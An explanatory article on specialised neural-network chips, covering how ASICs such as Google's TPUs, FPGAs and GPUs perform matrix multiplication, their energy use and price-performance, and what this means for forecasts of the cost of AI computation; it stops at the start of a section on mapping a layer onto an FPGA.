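# Specialised chips for neural networks (ASICs and FPGAs) and forecasts of the price of AI computation

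## What are ASICs and FPGAs, and how is the price of computation measured?

An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip designed for one class of task, with circuits that are fixed before manufacture. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose owner can reconfigure its circuits after manufacture. Both can run neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind almost all current AI. They are alternatives to graphics processing units (GPUs) for this work, most of which come from the American company Nvidia. Google designs an AI ASIC called the TPU, and Amazon designs one called Trainium.

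Much of the interest in these chips is financial. The research group Epoch AI, in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), put chips and the computing time to run them at 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which it had breakdowns. A chip that does the same arithmetic for less money changes what those companies can afford to build, and perhaps when they can build it.

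### The arithmetic

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers (the weights) and adds up the results. Written compactly, this is matrix multiplication, a matrix being a grid of numbers. Take a toy layer with two inputs and two outputs, and feed it two examples at once. The rows of the left-hand grid are the examples and the middle grid holds the weights:

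$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 0 & 3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2 & 7\\ 6 & 15\end{pmatrix}$$

The 7 comes from the first row of examples and the second column of weights, since 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. The other three entries are calculated the same way. No entry depends on another, so four circuits could calculate all four at once.

Engineers count the operations in a matrix multiplication as twice the product of its three dimensions. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, uses this rule throughout. For two 2 × 2 matrices, it gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 operations. Doing the calculation by hand takes only eight multiplications and four additions, but the convention counts one addition for every multiplication because the hardware adds each product to a running total that starts at zero. Real layers are much bigger.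 One with 16,384 × 4,096 weights needs about 134 million operations for a single input.

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights over many examples to find good ones, and inference means running the finished network. Both consist mainly of large numbers of identical matrix multiplications, as Hwang pointed out in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). This repetition makes specialised hardware attractive.

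### Four kinds of chip

Hwang describes a trade-off between flexibility and performance, and the four chip types fall roughly along it. The central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor in every laptop, is the most flexible. It has a few powerful cores, which can run any program but handle only a few tasks at a time. A GPU has many smaller cores working in parallel. Its designers built it to process images, which involves repeating the same calculation for every pixel, but the design also turned out to suit neural networks.

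An FPGA is a collection of standard logic blocks, and a programmer decides how they connect after the chip has left the factory. It does not run a stored program in the way that CPUs and GPUs do. Its place on the scale is a little arbitrary, because the owner can change its function completely, but not as quickly or easily as loading new software. An ASIC is at the fixed end. Most ASICs have nothing to do with AI, and TechTarget gives the chips in coffee makers, alarm clocks and network switches as examples. Chips nearer the fixed end are faster and use less energy, because they do less besides the arithmetic. They also require a custom design project, which pays off only if the owner needs a lot of chips.

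That textbook picture is somewhat misleading for today's AI hardware. CSET's *AI Chips*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, grouped GPUs, FPGAs and AI-specific ASICs together, in contrast to CPUs. All three are usually called "accelerators". Since then, GPUs have become much more like ASICs. NVIDIA (2022) introduced its H100 as a chip for AI, scientific computing and data analytics, "not graphics processing". Only two of the chip's 66 processing clusters can run graphics programs.

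The H100, a graphics processor (GPU), gets most of its speed at AI work from its Tensor Cores, circuits that only multiply matrices and add up the results. In NVIDIA's preliminary figures, the Tensor Cores perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and the chip's ordinary cores perform 120 trillion, so the Tensor Cores provide about eight-ninths of the combined speed. *How To Scale Your Model* defines a TPU as a core for matrix multiplication attached to a stack of fast memory. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) defines a modern GPU in almost the same words, as "a bunch of compute cores that specialize in matmul" with fast memory attached.

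The TPU is less fixed than "application-specific" suggests. It fetches and carries out instructions, has a separate unit for additions and comparisons, and can run networks that did not exist when Google designed it. Google fixed the class of operation rather than a particular network. The TPU still differs from a GPU such as Nvidia's H100, which divides its work among 132 small processors, while a TPU has one or two large cores, with very little control circuitry per unit of arithmetic. But both chips are specialised for the same job, so specialisation may not explain the whole difference in price between an Nvidia GPU and a Google TPU.

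### Units

In AI, compute means an amount of calculation. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The two units are easy to confuse, and *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 series of articles, suggests thinking of the amount of compute as a distance. The time needed to cover it depends on the speed of the vehicle, which here is the chip.

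A speed in FLOP/s means little without the precision, the number of bits (binary digits) that store each number. Using fewer bits makes numbers less exact, but neural networks tolerate this well, and halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 67 trillion FLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 1,979 trillion for 16-bit arithmetic on the Tensor Cores. The 16-bit figure assumes that the chip can skip part of the work because the weights contain zeros in a regular pattern, a feature that doubles the nominal speed. Without this feature, the 16-bit speed is about 989 trillion, which is the figure to use for ordinary networks. The 8-bit speed without it is about 1,979 trillion.

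Price-performance is the computing speed, or the total computation, that one dollar buys. At $26,000, an H100 gives 2.6 billion FLOP/s per dollar at 32 bits and 38 billion at 16 bits, nearly fifteen times as much. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) plots peak 32-bit speed, so it leaves out most of the speed an H100 offers for AI. Epoch AI adjusts for precision by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit width. On that measure, the H100 gives about 610 billion bit-operations per second per dollar at both 16 and 8 bits.

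All of these are peak speeds. Real workloads fall short of them, usually because data arrive too slowly, and the share of the peak they achieve is called utilisation. The H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor. In the time it takes to read one 16-bit (two-byte) weight, the arithmetic circuits could perform about 590 operations, enough to apply that weight to 295 inputs. With 295 inputs ready, the circuits can in principle stay busy, but with only one they are idle more than 99% of the time. How To Scale Your Model gives a threshold of 271 inputs in a similar case for one of Google's smaller TPUs. Training usually has enough inputs, but a chatbot with few users may not. Splitting a job over many chips also lowers utilisation, because the chips have to wait for one another's results.

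The price in dollars can mean at least three things. The purchase price is what a buyer pays for the chip. The rental price is what a cloud company charges for using it, normally in dollars per GPU-hour. Total cost of ownership is the purchase price plus power, cooling, networking, buildings and upkeep over the system's life. Even the purchase price is hard to determine, because most AI chips have no list price and Epoch AI has to estimate it from reported deals and executives' statements. For the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves, Epoch AI counts what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. It acknowledges that this makes them look cheaper relative to Nvidia chips, whose price includes Nvidia's profit.

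### What a dollar buys on an H100

To get from a speed to a total amount of computation, multiply by the time the chip is in use:

$$\text{FLOP per dollar}=\frac{\text{peak FLOP/s}\times\text{utilisation}\times\text{seconds of life}}{\text{chip price}+\text{running costs}}$$

Epoch AI's 2025 price for the H100 is $26,000, and the chip's 16-bit peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s. If it runs at 40% utilisation for four years, or about 126 million seconds, it performs 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 1.26 × 10⁸ ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP. That is about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar of chip price.

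The 40% and the four years are both uncertain. The 40% is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it, so at 20% a dollar buys half as much computation. The four years have better support. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading AI chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, though individual designs ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years. Chips are still used for less demanding work after that.

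Electricity adds to the cost. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so allowing 1 kilowatt leaves some power for the rest of the server and for cooling. Using 1 kilowatt for four years, or about 35,000 hours, costs roughly $2,800 at an assumed $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. This raises the total cost to $28,800 and lowers the result to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

So over four years the electricity costs about a tenth as much as the chip. *Transformative AI and Compute* reached a similar ratio for the previous generation, with a bill of $6,800 a year on hardware costing $200,000 to $300,000. (The text calls this hardware an A100, but the 6.5 kilowatts it assumes fit a whole server.)

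This is why energy efficiency (FLOP/s per watt) and price-performance (FLOP/s per dollar) need separate treatment. A chip with the H100's speed and price but half its power use would save its owner $1,400 out of $28,800, or about 5%. A chip with the same speed and power use as the H100 but half the price would save 45%. An announcement that a new chip is several times more efficient per watt is therefore weak evidence of what its computation will cost.

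Performance per dollar and performance per watt are easy to confuse because they have improved at about the same rate. Epoch AI finds that the watts drawn per dollar of AI chips have stayed roughly flat. Reducing power use is worth much more than it saves on the electricity bill when a data centre cannot get a bigger grid connection, because halving the power per chip lets its owner install twice as many chips.

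The example also leaves out the server around the chip, the network between servers, and the building. In the *Estimation* notes for its data on AI computing clusters, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's cost by 1.64 to include the server and by another 1.23 to include the rest of the cluster, which raises $26,000 to about $52,400. (Epoch AI then takes off 15% for bulk discounts, but this calculation skips that step because the $26,000 is already an estimate of what buyers paid.) In the same notes, it multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.82 for the other equipment and by 1.14 for cooling and other losses in the building. An H100 at full load therefore accounts for 1.45 kilowatts and an electricity bill of about $4,100. These figures still exclude the cost of the building, staff and repairs.

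Rental prices cover all of these, plus the cloud company's profit and the risk that its chips sit idle. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers were paying $2.74 per GPU-hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. At $2.74 per hour and 40% utilisation, a dollar buys about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

| What the dollar pays for | Cost over four years | FLOP per dollar |
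|---|---|---|
| H100 chip alone | $26,000 | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Chip, plus electricity at 1 kW | $28,800 | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Chip, server and network, plus electricity at 1.45 kW | $56,500 | 0.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Rental at $2.74 an hour | $96,100 | 0.5 × 10¹⁸ |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of 3.7, even though the same chip does the same work in both. Rental prices also depend on market conditions. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rental prices rose 40% in 2026 as demand for AI services jumped, although the chip itself had not changed. The purchase price is probably better for tracking technical progress, and the rental price for estimating what a developer without its own data centre can afford this year.

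### Why forecasters care

Our World in Data attributes much of the recent progress in AI to scaling up computing power, data and model size. If what a system can do depends on the compute used to build it, then the price of compute helps determine when somebody can afford to build it. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes a forecasting model that multiplies the money a developer spends by the computation each dollar buys and by the efficiency of the algorithms. Hardware prices enter only through the second factor, and the whole approach relies on the premise that capability depends on compute. Suppose, for illustration, that some future system needs 10²⁷ FLOP of training. At the H100's 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, that uses up about $520 million worth of chips. A developer prepared to spend that much can start now, but one with $260 million has to wait until price-performance doubles or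 find an algorithm that needs half the compute.

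## Why does a specialised chip need less energy, and how large was the first gain?

An ordinary processor uses very little of its energy on arithmetic. Most of it goes on reading and interpreting instructions and moving numbers around. The usual evidence is a table by the electrical engineer Mark Horowitz, which lists the energy used by different operations in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. The computer architect John Hennessy of Stanford reproduced it in a January 2026 talk, *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*.

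| Action | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit integers | 0.03 |
| Add two 32-bit integers | 0.1 |
| Multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Access the registers | 6 |
| Control one instruction | 20–40 |
| Access the level 1 cache | 10 |
| Access the level 2 cache | 20 |
| Access the level 3 cache | 100 |
| Access DRAM outside the chip | 1,300–2,600 |

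Registers are small memories right beside the arithmetic circuits. A cache is a larger memory on the chip that holds recently used data. A typical CPU has three levels of cache, and each is bigger, further away and takes more energy to read than the one before. DRAM is the computer's main memory and sits on separate chips. One access to it takes more energy than a thousand 16-bit multiplications.

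The figures are for a 45-nanometre manufacturing process, which the leading chipmakers moved past more than a decade ago. Every figure would be lower on a current chip, but memory has shrunk more slowly than arithmetic circuits, so the gap between the energy needed to fetch a number and the energy needed to compute with it has probably widened.

### Where a CPU's energy goes

Take one step of a matrix multiplication on a simple CPU: multiply an input by a weight and add the product to a running total, all in 16-bit floating-point numbers. Suppose the input and the total are already in registers and the weight is in the level 1 cache. The CPU needs three instructions, to load the weight, multiply and add. For the addition, Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, gave a cost of 0.4 pJ. (Bill Dally is Nvidia's chief scientist, and his talk included another version of Horowitz's table,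 with silicon areas.) At 30 pJ of control per instruction, the bill is:

| Item | Energy (pJ) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Control, three instructions | 90 | 75% |
| Registers, three accesses | 18 | 15% |
| Level 1 cache, one access | 10 | 8% |
| The multiplication and the addition | 1.5 | 1% |

If the weight has to be read from DRAM instead, the total energy rises from about 120 pJ to about 1,400 pJ, and the arithmetic's share of it falls to 0.1%.

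The example somewhat understates the efficiency of CPUs, because real ones have vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once and so spread the energy used for control across them. But Stanford CS149's *Hardware Specialization* (2025), a lecture from a course on parallel computing, includes measurements of video encoding in which the arithmetic circuits used only a small part of the energy even with vector instructions. The figure of 30 pJ per instruction is also rather low for a sophisticated core. Dally cites 250 pJ for an instruction on an ARM processor, of which a 16-bit integer addition accounts for 0.032 pJ.

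Control uses this much energy because a CPU has to be able to run any program. The processor reads and decodes each instruction, checks whether it depends on results that are not ready yet, finds a free circuit and moves the operands there. Then it does the calculation and moves the result back.

### What a neural-network chip can leave out

The steps of a matrix multiplication are the same every time, so a chip that does little else needs few instructions and few of these checks. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes Google's first TPU, which the company had been running in its data centres since 2015. The chip has about a dozen instructions. A single instruction can multiply a batch of 200 inputs by a 256 × 256 grid of weights, which takes 13 million multiply-adds. Even if controlling that instruction took several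 hundred picojoules, the control energy per multiply-add would be negligible. Google's engineers also left out most of the machinery that makes a CPU fast on average, such as caches and the circuits that predict which instruction will come next.

Lower precision reduces the energy and chip area needed for the arithmetic itself. In Dally's version of the table, multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2 pJ, against 3.7 pJ for two 32-bit floating-point numbers. The first TPU multiplies 8-bit integers and adds up the products in 32 bits, so that long sums do not overflow. By Dally's figures, the multiplier and adder for this use 0.3 pJ per step and occupy 419 square micrometres of silicon. Their 32-bit floating-point equivalents use 4.6 pJ and occupy 11,884 square micrometres, about 15 times the energy and 28 times the area.

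Running a network on 8-bit integers loses some accuracy, because engineers must map every weight and input onto one of 256 levels, a step known as quantisation. Trained networks usually remain accurate enough to use. *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* (Sato and Young, 2017) reports that quantisation shrank the image-recognition network Inception from 91 megabytes to 23. Almost everyone trained networks in floating point at the time, so the first TPU was for inference only.

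Once the arithmetic uses this little energy, fetching the data accounts for an even larger share of the total. In Dally's table, a 32-bit read from DRAM takes 640 pJ and brings in four 8-bit weights, or 160 pJ per weight. If the chip uses a weight only once, fetching it takes more than 500 times as much energy as the multiply-add. With a batch of 200 inputs, the chip uses the weight 200 times, so the fetch takes 0.8 pJ per multiply-add, still more than the 0.3 pJ for the arithmetic. Reading from memory on the chip takes less energy than reading from DRAM. Dally gives 5 pJ per 32-bit word for a small memory close to the arithmetic and 50 pJ for a large one further away.

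A chip that needs less control also has more silicon left for other things. Hennessy compared Google's second TPU, the TPU v2 of 2017, with one core of Intel's Skylake CPU:

| Use of the silicon | TPU v2 | Skylake core |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 39% | 21% |
| Memory or cache | 44% | 33% |
| Control | 2% | 30% |
| Interfaces | 15% | – |
| Memory management | – | 12% |
| Other | – | 4% |

The two columns are not quite comparable, because one covers a whole chip and the other a single core, but the share for control clearly falls almost to zero. The share for arithmetic less than doubles, so the layout of the chip cannot explain most of the TPU's advantage. The smaller size of the TPU's multipliers matters more. The first TPU had 65,536 multipliers, while one processor of Nvidia's K80 GPU had 2,496 on a larger piece of silicon.

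### How a systolic array works

The first TPU arranges its 65,536 multipliers in a systolic array, a grid of simple multiply-add circuits that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. The chip would use much more energy if each multiplier fetched its own numbers from memory. H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson described the idea in the late 1970s. The name refers to the heart, because data move through the grid in regular pulses.

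The toy multiplication from the previous section shows how it works. The examples are on the left and the weights in the middle:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 0 & 3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2 & 7\\ 6 & 15\end{pmatrix}$$

Each of the four cells in a 2 × 2 array stores the weight from the same position in the weight matrix. Inputs enter from the left and move one cell to the right at every tick of the chip's clock. At each tick, a cell multiplies the input from its left by its stored weight, adds any partial sum from above, and passes the result down.

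The first number of each example (1, then 3) enters the top row. The second (2, then 4) enters the bottom row one tick later, so that it meets the right partial sum.

| Tick | Top left (weight 2) | Top right (weight 1) | Bottom left (weight 0) | Bottom right (weight 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | | | |
| 2 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 0 + 2 = 2, out | |
| 3 | | 3 × 1 = 3 | 4 × 0 + 6 = 6, out | 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, out |
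| 4 | | | | 4 × 3 + 3 = 15, out |

At tick 3, for instance, the bottom-right cell receives a 2 from its left neighbour and a 1 from the cell above. Its weight is 3, so it calculates 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, the top-right entry of the answer. After four ticks, all four entries have left the bottom of the grid.

The array performed eight multiply-adds with eight reads from memory (four inputs and four weights) and four writes. A processor that read both factors and the running total from memory for each multiply-add, then wrote the new total back, would have needed 24 reads and eight writes.

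This saving grows with the size of the grid. The first TPU's grid has 256 × 256, or 65,536, cells, so the chip reads an input once and uses it 256 times. Each cell can do one multiply-add per clock tick, or 700 million a second. Counting each multiply-add as two operations, the whole grid can do 65,536 × 2 × 700 million, or about 92 trillion, operations a second.

In the toy example, half the cells are idle on average, because the array has to fill and then drain. The TPU mostly avoids this by sending batches through back to back and loading the next set of weights in the background. Cells also go unused when a matrix doesn't fit the array, which is harder to avoid. One of Google's speech and text networks used 600 × 600 weight matrices, which the TPU had to cut into nine tiles of 256 × 256. Only 61% of the positions in those tiles held a real weight. A 512 × 512 array would need four tiles,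 with only 34% of the positions in use. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the larger array would have taken 32 microseconds for this matrix instead of 18. Larger arrays reuse data more, but they only help networks whose dimensions suit them.

### The first TPU against the chips of 2015

Google began the project in 2013, after it projected that three minutes of voice search per user per day would force it to double its data centres if it ran the speech recognition networks on ordinary CPUs. It aimed for ten times the cost-performance of GPUs and had the chip in service 15 months later.

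Jouppi and colleagues ran their tests on six networks from Google's services, which together represented 95% of the TPU's work. Two were multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of neural network (61% of use). Two were LSTMs, which process a sequence such as speech or text step by step (29%), and two were convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across an image or a Go board (5%). The tests covered only inference, and the TPU did its arithmetic on 8-bit integers.

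The competitors were chips that Google had in the same data centres: Intel's 18-core Haswell CPU and Nvidia's K80 GPU. A K80 card carries two processors, and the speed results are for one of them. Jouppi and colleagues summed up that the TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast as its contemporaries and performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. Those ranges combine different baselines, and it helps to separate them:

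| Advantage of the TPU | Over the Haswell CPU | Over the K80 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per processor | 14.5–29.2 | 13.2–15.3 |
| Speed per watt, whole server | 17–34 | 14–16 |
| Speed per watt, without the host server | 41–83 | 25–29 |

In each pair, the lower figure is a geometric mean, which counts the six networks equally, and the higher one is an average weighted by how much Google used each network. The 30-fold speed-up is therefore a comparison with the CPU. The TPU was about 13 to 15 times as fast as the GPU on either average.

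The 80-fold figure for performance per watt also compares the TPU with the CPU, and it excludes the power used by the host, the ordinary server that an accelerator plugs into. Google used this measure to justify the project, and it makes sense for a company deciding whether to add cards to servers it already owns. But a TPU cannot run without a host, so the figure that includes the host seems more relevant to the cost of a whole service. By that measure, the TPU's performance per watt was 14 to 16 times the GPU's.

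Results also varied very widely around the averages. The TPU was 60 times as fast as the GPU on one of the perceptrons, but no faster on one of the LSTMs. This was mainly because the TPU could read only 34 gigabytes of weights a second from its DRAM, against 160 for the K80, and on four of the six networks the array had to wait for data. Across the six, the chip averaged 21 trillion operations a second, of a possible 92 trillion. On the LSTM where it only matched the GPU, it managed 2.8 trillion, or 3% of the peak. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that with the K80's type of memory, the TPU's performance per watt would have been nearly 70 times the GPU's and 200 times the CPU's, excluding the host.

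### Why response times mattered

Many of these networks served people who were waiting for an answer. For one of the perceptrons, the developers required 99% of requests to finish within about 7 milliseconds. Accelerators work best on large batches, but a larger batch takes longer to process.

The K80 GPU could stay within the 7-millisecond limit only with batches of 16 requests. At that size it processed about 13,500 requests a second, 37% of the 36,500 it reached with batches of 64. The TPU could handle batches of 200 within the limit because its timing is more predictable and its peak speed much higher. It processed 225,000 requests a second, which was 80% of its maximum and 17 times the K80's rate under the same limit.

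With no time limit, the TPU's lead over the K80 on this network would have been a factor of 7.7. The K80 needed 8.3 milliseconds for its batches of 64, so raising the limit by 1.3 milliseconds would have cut the lead by more than half. A Google service did require this limit, but developers sometimes changed such limits. The team behind one of the LSTMs asked for 10 milliseconds in 2014 and tightened this to 7 when it moved the network to the TPU.

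### Watts instead of dollars

Jouppi and colleagues used performance per watt as a stand-in for performance per dollar, which they did not publish, reasoning that power and total cost are correlated. They considered total cost of ownership the best measure for a company that buys computers by the thousand, but Google would not reveal the prices it had negotiated.

Performance per watt is only loosely correlated with performance per dollar. For an H100, four years of electricity costs only about a tenth as much as the chip (see the previous section). A chip with a 29-fold advantage per watt could therefore have a much smaller advantage per dollar, or in principle a larger one if it is cheap to make.

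Sato and Young estimated that the TPU cost roughly an eighth as much to manufacture as the other chips. It was half their size, and by their rule of thumb the cost of a chip rises with the cube of its area. The estimate covers only the bare silicon, not the memory, the server or the design of the chip, so outsiders cannot tell from the published results whether the TPU met its target of ten times the cost-performance.

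### Was the comparison fair?

Jouppi and colleagues disclosed that they ran the networks on the Haswell CPU in floating point, although the chip has instructions for 8-bit integers. They converted one network to 8-bit code, which made it run about 3.5 times as fast on the CPU. If the others had gained as much, the TPU's advantage in performance per watt would have fallen from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.

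The choice of GPU caused more argument. AIwire (2017) pointed out that the K80 dated from November 2014 and used Nvidia's Kepler design, which was not meant for 8-bit or 16-bit neural-network calculations. By the time Google published its results, Nvidia was selling the P4 and P40, whose 8-bit instructions ran four times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, replied in April 2017 with a comparison based on the P40. Even in that comparison, the TPU was almost twice as fast and needed only a quarter of the power, according to DV Hardware's *NVIDIA CEO responds to Google TPU performance claims*. This speed difference matches the chips' peak rates, 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the TPU and 47 trillion for the P40, but it doesn't show which was faster on real networks, where the TPU often had to wait for memory. Tech Monitor reported that Nvidia also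 stressed the P40's high memory bandwidth and its ability to train networks as well as run them.

The TPU's advantage in energy efficiency depends heavily on which GPU it is compared with. The TPU is rated at 75 watts, the K80 at 150 per processor and the P40 at 250. In peak speed per watt of rated power, the TPU was 66 times as efficient as the K80 but only 6.5 times as efficient as the P40.

Jouppi and colleagues replied, reasonably, that the P40 was not available in early 2015, when Google was deploying the TPU, and that outsiders could not know how much of its peak speed it would keep under a 7-millisecond response limit. They added that the TPU could easily be improved, since faster memory alone could triple its speed. The P40 was also made on a newer manufacturing process, with 16-nanometre features instead of the TPU's 28, so the factor of 6.5 understates the advantage of the TPU's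 design.

The K80 is the right baseline for judging whether Google made a good decision, because it was what the company could buy. But comparing against it doesn't show how much an ASIC gains over a GPU in general, because the K80 lacked fast 8-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia could add while keeping the chip programmable.

### How GPUs took over the same ideas

Besides adding 8-bit instructions, Nvidia built circuits for multiplying matrices, called Tensor Cores, into its GPUs. The first GPU to have them was the V100, launched on 10 May 2017, a few weeks after Huang's reply (NVIDIA, 2017). Each Tensor Core multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds the result to a third in one clock cycle, which takes 64 multiply-adds. By Glenn K. Lockwood's count, the V100 has eight Tensor Cores in each of 80 processing blocks. That makes 40,960 multiply-adds per cycle, compared with 32,768 in the TPU v2, which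 Google announced the same month. In FedScoop's *The Era of AI Computing*, Nvidia put the V100 at 120 trillion operations a second and the TPU v2 at 45 trillion.

The gain in energy comes from spreading the cost of an instruction. Dally puts the overhead of a GPU instruction at 30 pJ, including fetching its operands, whatever arithmetic it then performs. These are again figures for a 45-nanometre process:

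| GPU instruction | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Overhead as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 | 30 | 95% |
| Four 16-bit multiply-adds, summed | 6 | 30 | 83% |
| One 16-bit matrix multiplication | 110 | 30 | 21% |
| One 8-bit matrix multiplication | 160 | 30 | 16% |

The 16-bit matrix instruction performs 64 multiply-adds, which reduces the energy for each multiply-add from 31.5 pJ to 2.2 pJ. A GPU could therefore use the same principle as the TPU to reduce this energy 14-fold while keeping the rest of its design.

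An ASIC therefore no longer has much to gain from cutting out control. If overhead is 21% of the energy of a matrix instruction, removing all of it would save 21%. An ASIC may save a bit more elsewhere, for example because a larger array reads its inputs less often, but nothing in the table would give another factor of ten.

The peak inference speed of Nvidia's chips rose about 1,000-fold over roughly a decade, from 4 trillion operations a second on the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100. Dally estimated that shorter number formats contributed a factor of 16, complex instructions such as those for matrices 12.5, skipping zeros in the weights 2, and better manufacturing only 2.5. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) extended the comparison to the newer B200 and its 4-bit numbers, which raised the speed-up to 5,000-fold and brought the gain in energy efficiency to 1,250-fold.

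Those numbers somewhat overstate the improvement, because they are the manufacturer's peak speeds and an operation on 4-bit numbers does less than one on 32-bit numbers. Even on a sceptical reading, most of the improvement came from lower precision and matrix circuits, which also gave the TPU its original advantage. These past gains don't show whether either company can achieve similar ones again.

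Google also borrowed ideas for the TPU v2, which switched to floating-point numbers so that it could train networks and used high-bandwidth memory. This memory raised the rate at which the chip could read data from 34 to about 700 gigabytes a second. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) observed in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* that most AI accelerators now have systolic arrays, narrow number formats and high-bandwidth memory. Google's engineers gave up some precision in the TPU v2's 16-bit format to cover a wider range of values, and Nvidia later supported that format in its A100.

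### The gap today

A Stanford CS149 lecture estimates, as a rule of thumb, that GPUs are about 10 times as efficient as a CPU and Google's TPU about 20 times. For circuits with a single fixed function, such as video decoders, the lecture gives 100 to 1,000 times, provided the work does not need floating-point arithmetic. Neural networks have mostly needed floating-point arithmetic, at least for training. The more energy the arithmetic takes, the less a chip can save by removing everything around it.

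Even a factor of two may overstate the TPU's advantage over the GPU for current chips. Google's Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, and Nvidia's B200 both reach about 4.5 to 4.6 thousand trillion 8-bit operations a second and have 192 gigabytes of memory, according to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*. XPU.pub found that Ironwood needs about as much power as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200. Their peak speed per watt is therefore nearly the same. The Next Web also reports that Ironwood is 2.8 times as efficient as the H100, but the H100 is an older GPU, so this comparison has the same problem as the one with the K80, to a lesser degree.

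Measured speeds are close as well. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, ran the language model Qwen3.5 on both companies' chips with 8-bit numbers. When each user received 20 tokens (pieces of words) a second, an Ironwood chip processed 9,364 tokens a second, 5% more than a B200's 8,903. At most other settings the Nvidia chips were faster. Google's software for running outside models is new and still improving, so the TPU may do better in later tests. But the test did not use the B200's 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood lacks.

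The TPU's large array saves energy, but some language models cannot fill it. Ironwood still multiplies 16-bit matrices in blocks of 256 × 256. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, one dimension of the attention layers is only 128 wide, so those multiplications can use at most half the array. A model with a width of 64 can use at most a quarter. Nvidia's Tensor Cores work on smaller blocks and lose little speed on either model, as Ibarra and colleagues explain.

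The newest GPUs have moved ahead of Google's TPUs in peak speed per chip. Tom's Hardware lists 12.6 thousand trillion 4-bit operations a second for the TPU 8t, Google's 2026 chip for training, and 35 thousand trillion for Nvidia's Rubin GPU. These figures don't measure speed per watt or per dollar, and a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them if they are cheap enough. Ibarra and colleagues found that Google's Ironwood TPU often produced tokens more cheaply than Nvidia's B200 GPU, even where it was slower, because it cost less per hour.

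## What can FPGAs do for neural networks, and why did ASICs and GPUs overtake them?

The first TPU needs only about a dozen instructions, but an FPGA can run a neural network without any, because its owner configures a circuit for the job instead of writing a program. In Arizona State University's *The hardware revolution behind AI* (2026), the engineer Aman Arora compares an FPGA to a giant breadboard, a board for wiring electronic components together, shrunk to the size of a chip. But the programmable wiring takes up most of the silicon, space that a chip with fixed circuits can use for arithmetic.

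### How the chip works

The basic part of an FPGA is the lookup table, a tiny memory that holds one answer for every combination of a few one-bit inputs. It can reproduce any logical function of those inputs, as *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) explains. Take a very simple neuron (one output of a layer) whose three inputs are each 0 or 1. Its weights are 2, 1 and −2, and it outputs 1 if the weighted sum is at least 1:

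| Inputs | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Stored output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The designer stores the eight bits in the last row, and the chip evaluates the neuron by reading one of them. *Exposing Hardware Building Blocks to Machine Learning Frameworks* (2020) proposes converting neurons into lookup tables in this way. The method works only for small functions, because every extra input doubles the size of the table. A table for the product of two 8-bit numbers would need 65,536 entries.

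On the Xilinx chips described in *Implementation of high-performance, sub-microsecond deep neural networks on FPGAs for trigger applications* (2019), each lookup table has six inputs and sits beside one or two flip-flops, each of which stores one bit between clock ticks. Programmable switches determine which table feeds which, so a designer can combine many tables into a larger circuit.

Multipliers built from lookup tables waste a lot of space, so manufacturers also include fixed blocks, which are in effect pieces of ASIC inside the FPGA. A multiplier block on these chips calculates w × i + b, where w has up to 18 bits, i up to 27 and b up to 48. Other blocks are small memories.

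### Mapping a small layer

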